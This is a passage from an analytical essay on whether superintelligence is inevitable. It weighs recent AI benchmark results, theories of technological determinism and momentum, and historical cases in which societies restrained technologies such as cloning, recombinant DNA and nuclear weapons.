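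The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models because it comes from a standard harness that is the same for every company. The higher figure comes from a harness with memory-management features that OpenAI designed. Larson would probably cite this difference in support of his view. He argued that DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, owed much of its success to engineers who had chosen the right search method for it, so people had supplied the abductive part. That argument partly applies here, but organising a model's memory is much less specific help than telling it how a game works. Even 62.7% is a very large improvement in under six months. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test, while the foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

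Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the 50 problems. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set, with 43 in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on these in September 2026. It also solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The corrections make the two scores not strictly comparable but can't explain most of the rise. A more serious caveat is that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has had access to many of its problems, although Epoch holds some back.

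Solving a problem with a known answer is easier than finding new mathematics. In September OpenAI also announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, for one class of geometric objects.

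Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Such a check is strong evidence that the reasoning is valid, but people still need to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and outside mathematicians have had almost no time to read them.

If even a modest share of the proofs hold up, it will be hard to maintain that machines can't form useful hypotheses. To prove a theorem, mathematicians usually have to guess which intermediate result would make it follow. This is close to what Peirce meant by abduction, but a machine can make many more bad guesses than a person and easily discard them, because mathematics gives it a way to tell good guesses from bad ones.

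### What is still in dispute

Most scientific doubts are now about what language models do badly, since there are few things left that they can't do at all. Marcus has emphasised their unreliability for years, and LeCun has argued that errors build up over a long answer. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the job, it will complete a 100-step job correctly only 37% of the time. But if it catches and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, the figure rises to 90%. Reliability on long tasks therefore depends on how well systems can check their own work, and the growth in the length of the tasks they complete suggests that they are getting better at it.

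Continual learning is another unsolved problem. After training, a model's connections normally stay fixed, and it retains what it learned on a job only if somebody saves notes for it or retrains it. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave this as one reason he thought AGI was about ten years away. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that well-organised notes can make up for much of this limitation, at least in short games. It is less clear that notes could replace the skill a surgeon or an engineer builds up over years.

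Models also need far more data than people do. A child hears about 100 million words in ten years, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on text about 100,000 times as long. LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours. Defenders reply that evolution prepared the teenager's brain, and that a trained model can also learn a new task from a few examples. A machine might become superintelligent and still learn inefficiently, but that inefficiency would hold it back in any field where data is scarce, including much of new science.

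The last doubt concerns judgement. Developers train models to reason by giving them problems whose answers a program can mark, such as mathematics and code, but no program can mark the choice of a research question or a foreign policy. AI agents failed on two research projects in the test by Kirgis and colleagues. That is a very small sample, but the projects required judgement, which is what Larson's argument was really about.

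Each of these doubts is specific enough for future results to count for or against it:

| Doubt | Would count against the doubters | Would count against the optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Systems finish month-long jobs nearly every time without correction | Success on long jobs stops improving as models improve elsewhere |
| Continual learning | A system new to a job becomes expert at it over several months, without retraining | Systems keep repeating mistakes that people have corrected, however many notes they keep |
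| Learning from little data | A model trained on as many words as a child hears can reason like an adult | Models stay weak wherever examples are scarce |
| Judgement | Experts who don't know the source regularly prefer machines' research to people's | Experts keep rejecting machines' open-ended work while scores in mathematics and coding rise |

Results of either kind would mainly be evidence about present methods, not about whether success was ever guaranteed. Larson said that deep learning couldn't lead to general intelligence, and the evidence since 2021 is mostly against that claim. He also said that nobody was entitled to be certain that general intelligence would arrive. No test score can refute this second claim, because something can happen without having been certain to happen.

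The same distinction applies if language models stall. Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel that language models are the wrong approach because they don't learn from their own experience. In the same interview, he called the succession of AI inevitable. He expects another method to succeed, much as neural networks did after rule-based programs failed. That is a reasonable hope, but one recovery is little evidence that there will always be another.

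The remaining doubts should affect a forecast more if they concern separate problems. Suppose that superintelligence requires solving all four problems, and that each has an 80% chance of being solved within twenty years. The chance of solving them all in that time is only 41% if they are independent, but 80% if one idea would solve them all.

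## The objection that people decide what is built

Even if scientists can solve every problem on the way to superintelligence, somebody still has to pay for the work, choose what to build and switch it on. Philosophers and historians have argued for decades about how free such decisions are. Most accept that technology often looks unstoppable, but they disagree about why.

### Ellul and Winner

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave a bleak answer in *The Technological Society* (1954). He used "technique" to mean any rational method of getting results as efficiently as possible, which covers advertising and office management as well as machines. Ellul argued that technique had become autonomous, developing without regard to what anyone wants or thinks is right. When one method is clearly more efficient, people adopt it almost automatically, because those who refuse fall behind. Each technique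 also creates problems that require more technique, as cars created a need for traffic lights and parking meters.

In a foreword to the American edition ten years later, Ellul wrote that his forecast would fail if there were a general war, if God intervened, or if enough people saw the danger and decided to assert their freedom. So even he didn't think the process was beyond all human control.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner accepted much of Ellul's description but explained it differently. He thought technology seems to run itself because people stop deciding about it. Thousands of engineers, managers and customers each make a small choice, nobody looks at what the choices add up to, and society drifts. People then adjust their aims to suit the tools they have. For example, a school that buys a machine for marking multiple-choice tests may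 end up teaching whatever the machine can mark. Winner later compared this to sleepwalking. As a partial cure, he suggested disconnecting some technologies for a while so people could learn how much they depended on them and whether they wanted them back.

Ellul and Winner would expect much the same outcome when nobody tries to steer a technology, so cases where people did try are more informative. Electric power is one of the best documented of these cases.

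### How electric power gained momentum

Thomas Hughes compared electric power systems in the United States, Britain and Germany in *Networks of Power* (1983). He counted banks, universities and government agencies as parts of these systems, along with the generators and cables. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (Understanding Society, 2020) summarises his view that technology "does not drive itself" and that social pressures shape its course as much as scientific and technical possibilities do.

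British towns shaped their electric power systems while the systems were still new. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a mid-1980s interview in American Heritage, Hughes said the British valued local government so highly that for many years they rejected large regional networks, which would have weakened it. On the eve of the First World War, Greater London had 65 electricity suppliers using ten different frequencies.

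The same technology took the opposite course in Chicago. Hirsh and Sovacool, in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*, describe how Samuel Insull took over a small company there in 1892, when the city had about twenty electricity firms, and had merged them into a near monopoly by 1907. He bought ever larger steam turbines, which made each unit of power cheaper. Other American companies did the same, and between 1892 and 1970 the household price of a kilowatt-hour fell from $5.44 to 10 cents, at 2004 prices. Low prices attracted customers. Banks, equipment makers and engineering schools came to rely on the industry's growth. As early as 1898, Insull argued for government regulation because it would protect his monopoly and reassure lenders. *Momentum* adds that large systems tend to absorb the parts of their surroundings that could disrupt them, for instance when big companies buy their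 suppliers.

By the 1920s all these groups had their own reasons to keep the system growing in the same direction, which is what Hughes meant by momentum. He wrote that the system could still change course through "a confluence of contingency, catastrophe and conversion".

The American electricity system did change course. In the 1960s turbines stopped becoming more efficient, and the largest plants proved unreliable. After 1973 fuel prices jumped and customers cut back on electricity. In 1978 Congress passed a law encouraging small power plants that reuse their waste heat, as well as research on wind and solar power. Hirsh and Sovacool say the law had a much larger effect than anyone intended, because it showed that outsiders could generate electricity as cheaply as the big utilities, which undermined the case for monopoly.

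Redirecting the mature American system took a technical failure, an oil crisis and a new law, while British councils had held back a young one with ordinary local politics. That fits Hughes's view that systems are easier to steer early on. But the British case also gives determinists some support, because the councils only delayed large power systems, by about a generation. In 1926 Parliament set up a national grid, which was running by 1933, and the small local stations gradually closed.

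### Which stage AI has reached

Winner wrote in a 1980 essay that people have by far the most freedom of choice when a technology first appears. The British scholar David Collingridge pointed out a difficulty the same year. At first nobody knows enough about a technology's effects to tell what to change, and by the time people do, changing it has become expensive.

AI has several features of a mature system. Large companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres, and governments count on AI for economic growth and defence. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) cites an estimate that the data-centre capacity under construction in North America rose from 2,688 to 5,341 megawatts during 2023, and a finding that almost every AI start-up depends on computing power from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Some AI companies have asked for regulation,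 as Insull did, though that doesn't show that they share his motives.

But AI's equipment ages much faster. A power station can run for forty years, while companies usually write off AI chips after five or six. If equipment of every age were equally common and everyone stopped buying more, then after two years a power system whose plants last forty years would have lost 5% of its capacity, and an AI industry whose chips last five would have lost 40%. The real loss would come later, because purchases have grown so fast that most AI chips are new. Investors therefore have to decide every few years whether to pay for new equipment, and much of AI's momentum depends on whether they still expect a profit. Published methods and downloaded models don't wear out, so the knowledge would remain.

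Superintelligence is at an earlier stage than AI in general. Hundreds of millions of people use language models, but no business or army depends on a superintelligence, and companies could keep selling present systems without ever building one. However, the same data centres, staff and investors support both current products and work on superintelligence, and many of the investors paid for the latter. AI development is probably harder to steer now than it was in 2015, but much easier to steer than the American electricity system was in 1960.

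### Choosing the order

Someone who thinks every useful technology will eventually arrive can still try to influence which ones come first. In 2002 Bostrom named this idea differential technological development. He proposed that people slow down dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them.

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 20 years and a defence against it in 30, with a 3% chance of catastrophe in each year between. The risk over those ten years is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. If people delay the dangerous technology by three years and bring the defence forward by five, both still arrive, but the gap shrinks to two years and the risk falls to 6%.

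Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, think the order is roughly fixed too. Drago replies that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields, and that tools for attacking computers don't have to come before tools for defending them. But in practice it can be hard to advance one without the other. A program that finds weaknesses in software is equally useful to people who want to repair it and people who want to break in.

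His main example is renewable energy. For decades, governments and investors paid for wind and solar power that cost more than coal, because they wanted an alternative to fossil fuels. The American law of 1978 was part of this effort, and Hirsh and Sovacool credit it with prompting work that cut the cost of solar power by about 70% between 1980 and 1995. The price of solar panels has tended to fall by about 20% each time total production doubles, so a thousandfold increase, which is about ten doublings, would reduce the price to about 11% of what it was (0.8¹⁰). Early buyers of expensive panels therefore helped make later ones cheaper.

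Drago's example of renewable energy shows that people can deliberately make a technology arrive sooner, though the figure given is too high. Renewables provide closer to a third of the world's electricity than the nearly half that Drago reports. Nearly half is roughly their share of generating capacity, which is higher than their share of electricity because the sun doesn't always shine.

Barnett and colleagues answer that a technology is easy to restrain when something else does the job almost as well, but that nothing else will do the job of fully autonomous AI. Drago points out that solar power was a poor substitute for coal until people spent money improving it. He suggests investing in the same way in AI assistants that work for one person, and in powerful but narrow systems such as AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He admits that nobody can know in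 advance whether these would keep up with full automation.

The world burned more coal in 2024 than in any earlier year, so renewables have so far mostly added to fossil fuels rather than replaced them. They still help, because every tonne of coal left in the ground reduces the damage. But if superintelligence is dangerous, a single one may be enough to cause the harm, and then good substitutes for it would help only if they made people more willing to agree not to build it.

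Determinists think humanity can't reach such an agreement. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that this treats humanity's poor coordination as permanent. He concedes that humanity doesn't yet act much like a single agent, but he thinks it is moving in that direction. A civilisation able to act deliberately, he thinks, could choose which technologies to develop. He sees a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build AI that makes human labour worthless.

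Kulveit is right that past failures to coordinate don't prove that future attempts will fail. States can now monitor a rival's shipyards by satellite, which no ruler could do in 1500, and better ways of checking on AI development could make an agreement easier to trust. But coordination can also get worse, and it would have to improve before superintelligence arrives to make any difference.

### Does inevitability excuse anyone?

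Drago calls Mechanize's view "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. He accuses people of using inevitability to excuse themselves for speeding up technologies they know to be harmful. He compares "the incentives made me do it" to a soldier's defense that he was following orders.

The name is a little unfair to Calvin, who taught that sinners deserve blame even though God has already settled their fate. It's also a little unfair to Barnett and colleagues, who say only that the course of civilisation is fixed "to a first approximation", and who leave people the choice of whether to hasten automation. But that exception is large, because if people can hasten automation, they are responsible at least for their effect on when it happens.

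A fixed outcome wouldn't obviously excuse anyone either. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described cases like that of a man who decides to shoot someone, unaware that a hidden observer would have forced him to do it if he had hesitated. The victim was going to die in any case, but most people still blame the man, because he acted for his own reasons. Similarly, "If I don't build it, somebody else will" may show that refusing would achieve little, which matters a lot to people who judge actions by their results, but it doesn't show that the person who goes ahead isn't responsible.

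Drago also doubts that leading AI researchers are easy to replace, since Meta reportedly offered one of them $1 billion and then $1.5 billion. A company wouldn't pay that for somebody whose refusal made no difference. He is less convincing when he says that people who really believed superintelligence was inevitable wouldn't bother to campaign for it. Marx campaigned for a revolution he considered certain, and people who are sure that something will happen can still want it sooner.

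### Studying inevitability as rhetoric

The claim that superintelligence is inevitable can be useful to the people who make it, so several researchers have studied how it spreads and how people use it in arguments.

In a historical and conceptual study, Fisher and Severini examine how Bostrom predicted the arrival of human-level AI in *Superintelligence*. He set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts instead. They think the experts' answers probably reintroduced the assumptions behind those arguments. Only 31% of the people invited to the main survey replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's organisers had run. People who attend a conference on AGI, or answer questions about it, probably take the idea seriously already.

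In the survey, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040 among respondents from the AGI conferences and 2050 among a separate group of highly cited AI researchers. If the highly cited group was less attached to the idea of a singularity, the bias was about ten years. This is weak evidence, because only 29 of the highly cited researchers replied and some may have shared the same assumptions.

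Leach studied the six hearings on AI that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She divided about fifteen hours of testimony into passages of roughly three lines and sorted them by theme. The three dominant themes were that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that it should serve American values and interests. She counts 21 witnesses in one place and 16 in another, ten of them from the technology industry. William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen."

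Leach concludes that senators took up such ideas from the industry and that this narrowed the laws they were willing to consider. Her evidence for the first point is mixed, since Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, four months before Dally did. The second point also needs qualifying, because Altman proposed a licensing agency at the same hearing, and Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley later published a plan to license the most powerful systems.

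She also sees a contradiction in the industry's testimony that AI is impossible to stop but so fragile that strict rules would stall it. The two claims are compatible if the speakers meant that AI will advance somewhere in the world but that regulation could make American companies lose their lead. Dally's bottle metaphor fits algorithms that anyone can already download, but not superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet.

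Barkett closely reads two essays from 2024, Altman's of about 1,000 words and Amodei's of about 10,000, and finds the same four rhetorical moves in both. Each man distances himself from prophets but then makes prophecies, mentions risks without letting them change his conclusion, makes companies like his own seem indispensable, and presents AGI as the next step in history. As an example of the last move, Altman writes of "the path to the Intelligence Age", which suggests that the destination existed before anyone set out.

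Some of Barkett's readings are open to question. Altman also says that the path is paved partly with "human will", which gives people a larger role than Barkett allows. When Amodei describes where humanity "was already headed", he is writing about democracy and the rule of law rather than AGI. And Barkett counts an author's admission of risk as another way of gaining authority, so it's hard to see what Amodei could have written that would count against the interpretation.

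*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) reports that Bareis and Katzenbach also found the claim in government policy papers from China, the United States, France and Germany. But it is far from universal. The paper compares one manifesto from each of three camps in the AI debate. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's present harms, says people may refuse a harmful system even if it is feasible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears human extinction, wants an international "off switch".

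Studies like these can show who calls AI inevitable, in what words, and which options drop out of the discussion when they do, but they can't show that the claim is false. An oil company may have selfish reasons to say that demand for oil will rise next year, and demand may still rise. Barkett says he isn't arguing that Altman and Amodei are wrong.

### How the belief can make itself true

In 1948 Robert Merton, the sociologist who later studied multiple discovery, coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". One of his examples was a solvent bank that fails because its customers hear that it's about to fail and all withdraw their money. Belief in an unstoppable AI race can be self-fulfilling in a similar way.

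In the earlier example where racing carries a 20% risk of disaster, a country does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 31% likely to do the same. Suppose two countries each put that chance at 40%, so both hold back. Advisers then convince both governments that rivals never stop, and their estimates fall to 20%. Both countries now race, and each takes the other's behaviour as proof that the advisers were right. Amodei's claim that stopping is untenable could have this effect on governments that accept it.

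Money can reinforce the belief. Oldenburg and Papyshev report that Bareis and Katzenbach describe a "lock-in" in which governments that have promised an AI revolution feel obliged to deliver it, and investments create pressure for returns. The atomic bomb project shows how such a commitment can outlast its original reason. The United States started the project largely because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but almost everyone else stayed, and the United States tested a bomb the following July.

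Belief can't make an impossible machine work. It also makes no difference in a true prisoner's dilemma, where each side races whatever it expects the other to do. And predicting a dangerous technology can prevent it, if the prediction alarms people enough to stop it.

### Many free choices, one predictable result

A careful determinist can accept nearly all of this, because people can choose freely and the total of their choices can still be fairly predictable. In the nineteenth century the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet found that the numbers of marriages and crimes in a country barely changed from year to year, although each was somebody's decision. Similarly, everyone in AI might choose freely and their choices might still lead to superintelligence.

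This kind of prediction works best when many people choose independently. Suppose N people each have a probability p of deciding to work on superintelligence. The share who do so typically differs from p by about

√(p(1 − p) / N)

With a thousand people and p at 50%, that is only 1.6 percentage points. But if people influence one another, so that any two choices have a correlation of ρ, the typical difference becomes

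√(p(1 − p) × [1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ])

Even a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 16 points, and adding more people hardly reduces it. Decisions about advanced AI are probably quite strongly correlated. Most are made by a handful of companies that watch one another closely and depend on the same chip factories and many of the same investors. An accident or a new law could change many minds in the same month.

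The determinist can reply that the average doesn't matter, because one determined developer is enough. If ten developers each have an independent 30% chance of carrying on, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. This is a better argument, but it also assumes that the developers' chances are independent. If there is a 20% chance that governments will impose a ban that stops all ten, the chance that at least one carries on falls to 78%.

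The determinist is right that people can be free and still be predictable. Your friends can be certain that you won't sell your house for a dollar, though you are free to do it. But an argument of this kind only predicts what people will choose, without giving them a reason to choose it. That matters most when the person making the prediction is one of the people choosing. When Blumenthal told the hearing that a pause wasn't going to happen, he was partly predicting the actions of the Senate, where he had a vote.

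## Whether societies have refused useful technologies

People have faced choices before about whether to use technologies that looked extremely valuable, and those choices bear on the prediction that nobody will stop superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues discuss two apparent counterexamples, human cloning and nuclear power. They argue that neither was a real test, because a country that rejects nuclear power can burn coal or gas at a similar cost, and cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone an advantage. They think governments may delay a technology that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" but can't prevent it.

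Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks economic forces are weaker than that. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies" and lists about ten areas in which she guesses that worries about safety or ethics have held back something valuable. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. She adds that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. That is an example of neglect rather than refusal, though, because nobody decided against penicillin.

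AI Impacts later studied three cases in detail: nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially. Its article *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the possible benefit of geoengineering at $1–10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1–10 billion, yet opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most experiments. The main reason for doubt, which the article also gives, is that nobody knows who could have captured these gains. A company that cooled the planet couldn't charge everyone who benefited, so any one decision-maker stood to gain much less than the world did, whereas AI companies can charge their customers.

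Both sides accept that societies often delay useful technologies. They disagree about whether anyone has given up a technology that had no good substitute and would have quickly given its owner a huge advantage. For each of the six cases below, it helps to know what people gave up, what they could use instead, how easily others could detect cheating, how many could have pursued the technology, how long they held back, and whether anyone pursued it anyway.

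### Cloning and gene editing

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of human beings, and nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have produced one, but never allowed independent tests. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported that they had cloned two monkeys, so human cloning is probably feasible. But they needed 79 embryos and 21 surrogate mothers to produce two healthy babies, and that low success rate alone would deter most doctors.

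Cloning also offers little that people want. Infertile couples have other treatments, and a government that cloned its best soldiers or scientists would have to wait about 25 years for the clones to grow up and train. At a discount rate of 7% a year, a dollar received in 25 years is worth 18 cents today. Barnett and colleagues therefore explain this case well. They also point out that one generation of restraint is a short record. By Lindy's Law, a refusal that has lasted 29 years has a 37% chance of lasting another 50.

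Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. Grace cites it as a technology that countries have barely pursued, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, and a third child followed. He was trying to protect the children from HIV, which their fathers had, but clinics already had a safe way to prevent the fathers from passing it on. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

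Nobody is known to have repeated He's project, even though hundreds of laboratories have the equipment to do so and outsiders learned of his work only around the time of the births. This is probably due partly to fear of punishment and disgrace, and partly to the risks to the child and parents' ability to avoid most inherited diseases by testing embryos. The restraint may not last, since at least two American start-ups announced in 2025 that they would work on embryo editing.

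### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying new genes might spread disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. Researchers seem to have complied, although the request had no legal force. In February 1975 scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety rules.

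The moratorium on recombinant DNA lasted about seven months, and scientists gave up almost nothing permanently. Genentech, the first large company to use the technique, started in 1976, and its partner Eli Lilly was selling insulin from bacteria by 1983. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing commercial and scientific rivals to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA before the American government had approved it. The moratorium is good evidence that a small field can stop quickly when most of its members know one another and depend on the same public funders, but no evidence that they could have stopped permanently.

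### Nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons the true test, because nothing else is nearly as powerful, and point out that many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. But far fewer did so than people once expected. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy said he could imagine ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. *JFK’s Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) notes that he raised the possible number to 25 in the same news conference. There were probably six in 1970, and SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) counts nine today. If the weapons had kept spreading at the pace of 1945 to 1963, there would now be about eighteen nuclear powers.

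Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and his prediction was conditional. Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963* quotes him as saying this would happen "unless we are successful". Countries signed a partial test ban in August 1963 and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the NPT, in 1968.

Governments have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, according to legal scholar Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia all once wanted the weapons, Fernando Borretti writes in *On Inevitability*. His example is a useful warning against judging by the outcome, because someone in 1963 could have made a strong case that nuclear proliferation was inevitable.

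A defender of Mechanize can reply that many of these countries had a substitute for the bomb. West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan relied on American protection, and the United States threatened to withdraw its support from South Korea and Taiwan if they built bombs. Sweden is a harder case for determinists. It was officially neutral, lay close to the Soviet Union, and had the science and industry to build a bomb, but it gave up the effort in the 1960s. But its leaders privately expected American help in a war.

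The two leading powers didn't restrain themselves in the same way. In 1946 the United States proposed to hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that the Soviet Union saw the proposal as an attempt to preserve America's lead, and that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. By then both had an interest in preventing other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

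The material for a nuclear bomb is hard to make, and inspectors can usually find the plants that make it. Even so, North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), left it and tested a bomb in 2006. About 12,000 warheads still exist, and SIPRI warns that the system of nuclear controls is weakening. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and in May NPT members ended a third review conference in a row without agreeing on a final document.

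### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop or stockpile germs as weapons. The United States had already ended its own programme in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and didn't want to encourage poorer countries to develop a cheap alternative. Most countries have joined the treaty, and AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that none openly has a biological weapons programme.

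The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Violations are hard to detect because the treaty provides for no routine inspections and a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons.

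Countries may have given up biological weapons because they are unreliable and can infect the army that uses them. The American government evidently found this argument persuasive, but the Soviet government did not, even though it also had nuclear weapons. Restraint has therefore been widespread, but with at least one enormous breach, which lasted almost twenty years. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of having secret programmes.

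### Nuclear power

Countries with similar technology have treated nuclear power very differently. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) contrasts France, which gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear reactors, with Italy, which closed its last reactors by 1990 after the Chernobyl disaster. Germany closed its last three in 2023. One analysis cited by AI Impacts estimated that closing half of Germany's reactors cost $3.4 billion a year, including climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. It valued the benefits, mainly less waste and a lower risk of accidents, at about $0.2 billion.

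The United States never banned nuclear power but almost stopped building reactors. Those begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. AI Impacts blames tightening safety rules, but is unsure whether anyone intended them to have that effect. The slowdown can't have started with the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because Palladium's *How America Lost the Atomic Age* (2023) reports that orders for new reactors had fallen to zero by 1978. Slower growth in electricity use after 1973 must also have contributed.

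AI Impacts estimates what Americans gave up by supposing that better rules would make nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, and that it replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity:

0.2 × 4 billion megawatt-hours × $20 = $16 billion a year

Americans spend about $400 billion a year on electricity, so the saving would be 4%. Compared with natural gas, it would be close to zero. The larger benefit would be about 20,000 fewer deaths a year from coal pollution, but power companies don't earn money by preventing those deaths. The case closely fits what Barnett and colleagues say about substitutes. It is also an example of a society accepting serious harm from a familiar technology to avoid one that frightens it.

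### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of life's molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, and living things use only one form of each. Biologists may eventually be able to build bacteria entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them. The scientists, several of whom had worked towards creating mirror-image cells, recommended that nobody make the bacteria.

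The warning came early, since the scientists thought it would take at least a decade to make a mirror-image cell. Researchers also give up very little by heeding it. Mirror-image molecules could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living cell. Nobody is known to have defied the warning so far, but it has not really been tested, because nobody could have made such a cell yet.

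| Case | Benefit given up | Substitutes | Ease of detection | Who could go ahead | Length of restraint | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small and slow | Fertility treatment | Hard before a birth | Some advanced laboratories | 29 years | None confirmed |
| Heritable gene editing | Uncertain and slow | Embryo testing | Hard before a birth | Hundreds of laboratories | About 11 years | He Jiankui's three children |
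| Recombinant DNA | A few months of research | Few | Hard, but in a small field | Dozens of laboratories | 7 months | None during the pause |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large military advantage | An ally's protection, for some | Fairly easy | About 40 countries | 56 years under the NPT | North Korea; Iraq and Libya tried |
| Biological weapons | Disputed | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Very hard | Dozens of countries | 51 years under the treaty | The Soviet Union, for almost 20 years; Iraq |
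| Nuclear power | Tens of billions of dollars a year in the US, including climate benefits | Coal, gas, renewables | Very easy | More than 30 countries | 36 years in Italy | None, but many countries never held back |
| Mirror-image bacteria | Small | Chemical synthesis | Probably hard | Nobody yet | Under 2 years | None known |

### Attempts that failed

Barnett and colleagues list their own cases. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries but couldn't contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs to Europe and the United States.

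Their most recent example is strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. The United States treated it as a weapon and restricted its export. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Barnett and colleagues say the government prosecuted developers, but it investigated Zimmermann for three years and then dropped the case without charging him. His supporters got around the export rules by printing the program as a book. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have let officials with legal authority decode private calls. Hardly anyone bought it, and a researcher soon found a flaw. By 2000 the government had lifted most of the export limits.

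Encryption had every feature that makes a technology hard to restrain. Banks and online shops needed it, nothing else did the job, and anyone with a computer could copy it in seconds without the government noticing. But Americans could legally use it within the country throughout, so the government was trying to limit its spread, not prevent its invention. Restrictions on the printing press and British machinery also targeted technologies that already existed. AI Impacts argues that preventing an invention is much easier than containing an existing one, because a copier has a working design and knows it is worthwhile. Developing something new usually takes a rare concentration of talent and money, and if rules break up one of these concentrations, the work doesn't always move elsewhere. All three failures are therefore weak evidence about a technology nobody has built, but better evidence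 about what would happen after somebody built a superintelligence that could be copied as a file.

### Missing evidence and movable definitions

Refusals are easy to undercount. Maas points out that a new weapon becomes famous, while a plan that a government rejected ends up in a footnote or a secret archive. For example, few people have heard that the physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. If societies refused 30 of every 100 valuable technologies, and historians knew about the other 70 but only 6 of the refusals, they would calculate a refusal rate of about 8% (6 of 76) instead of 30%.

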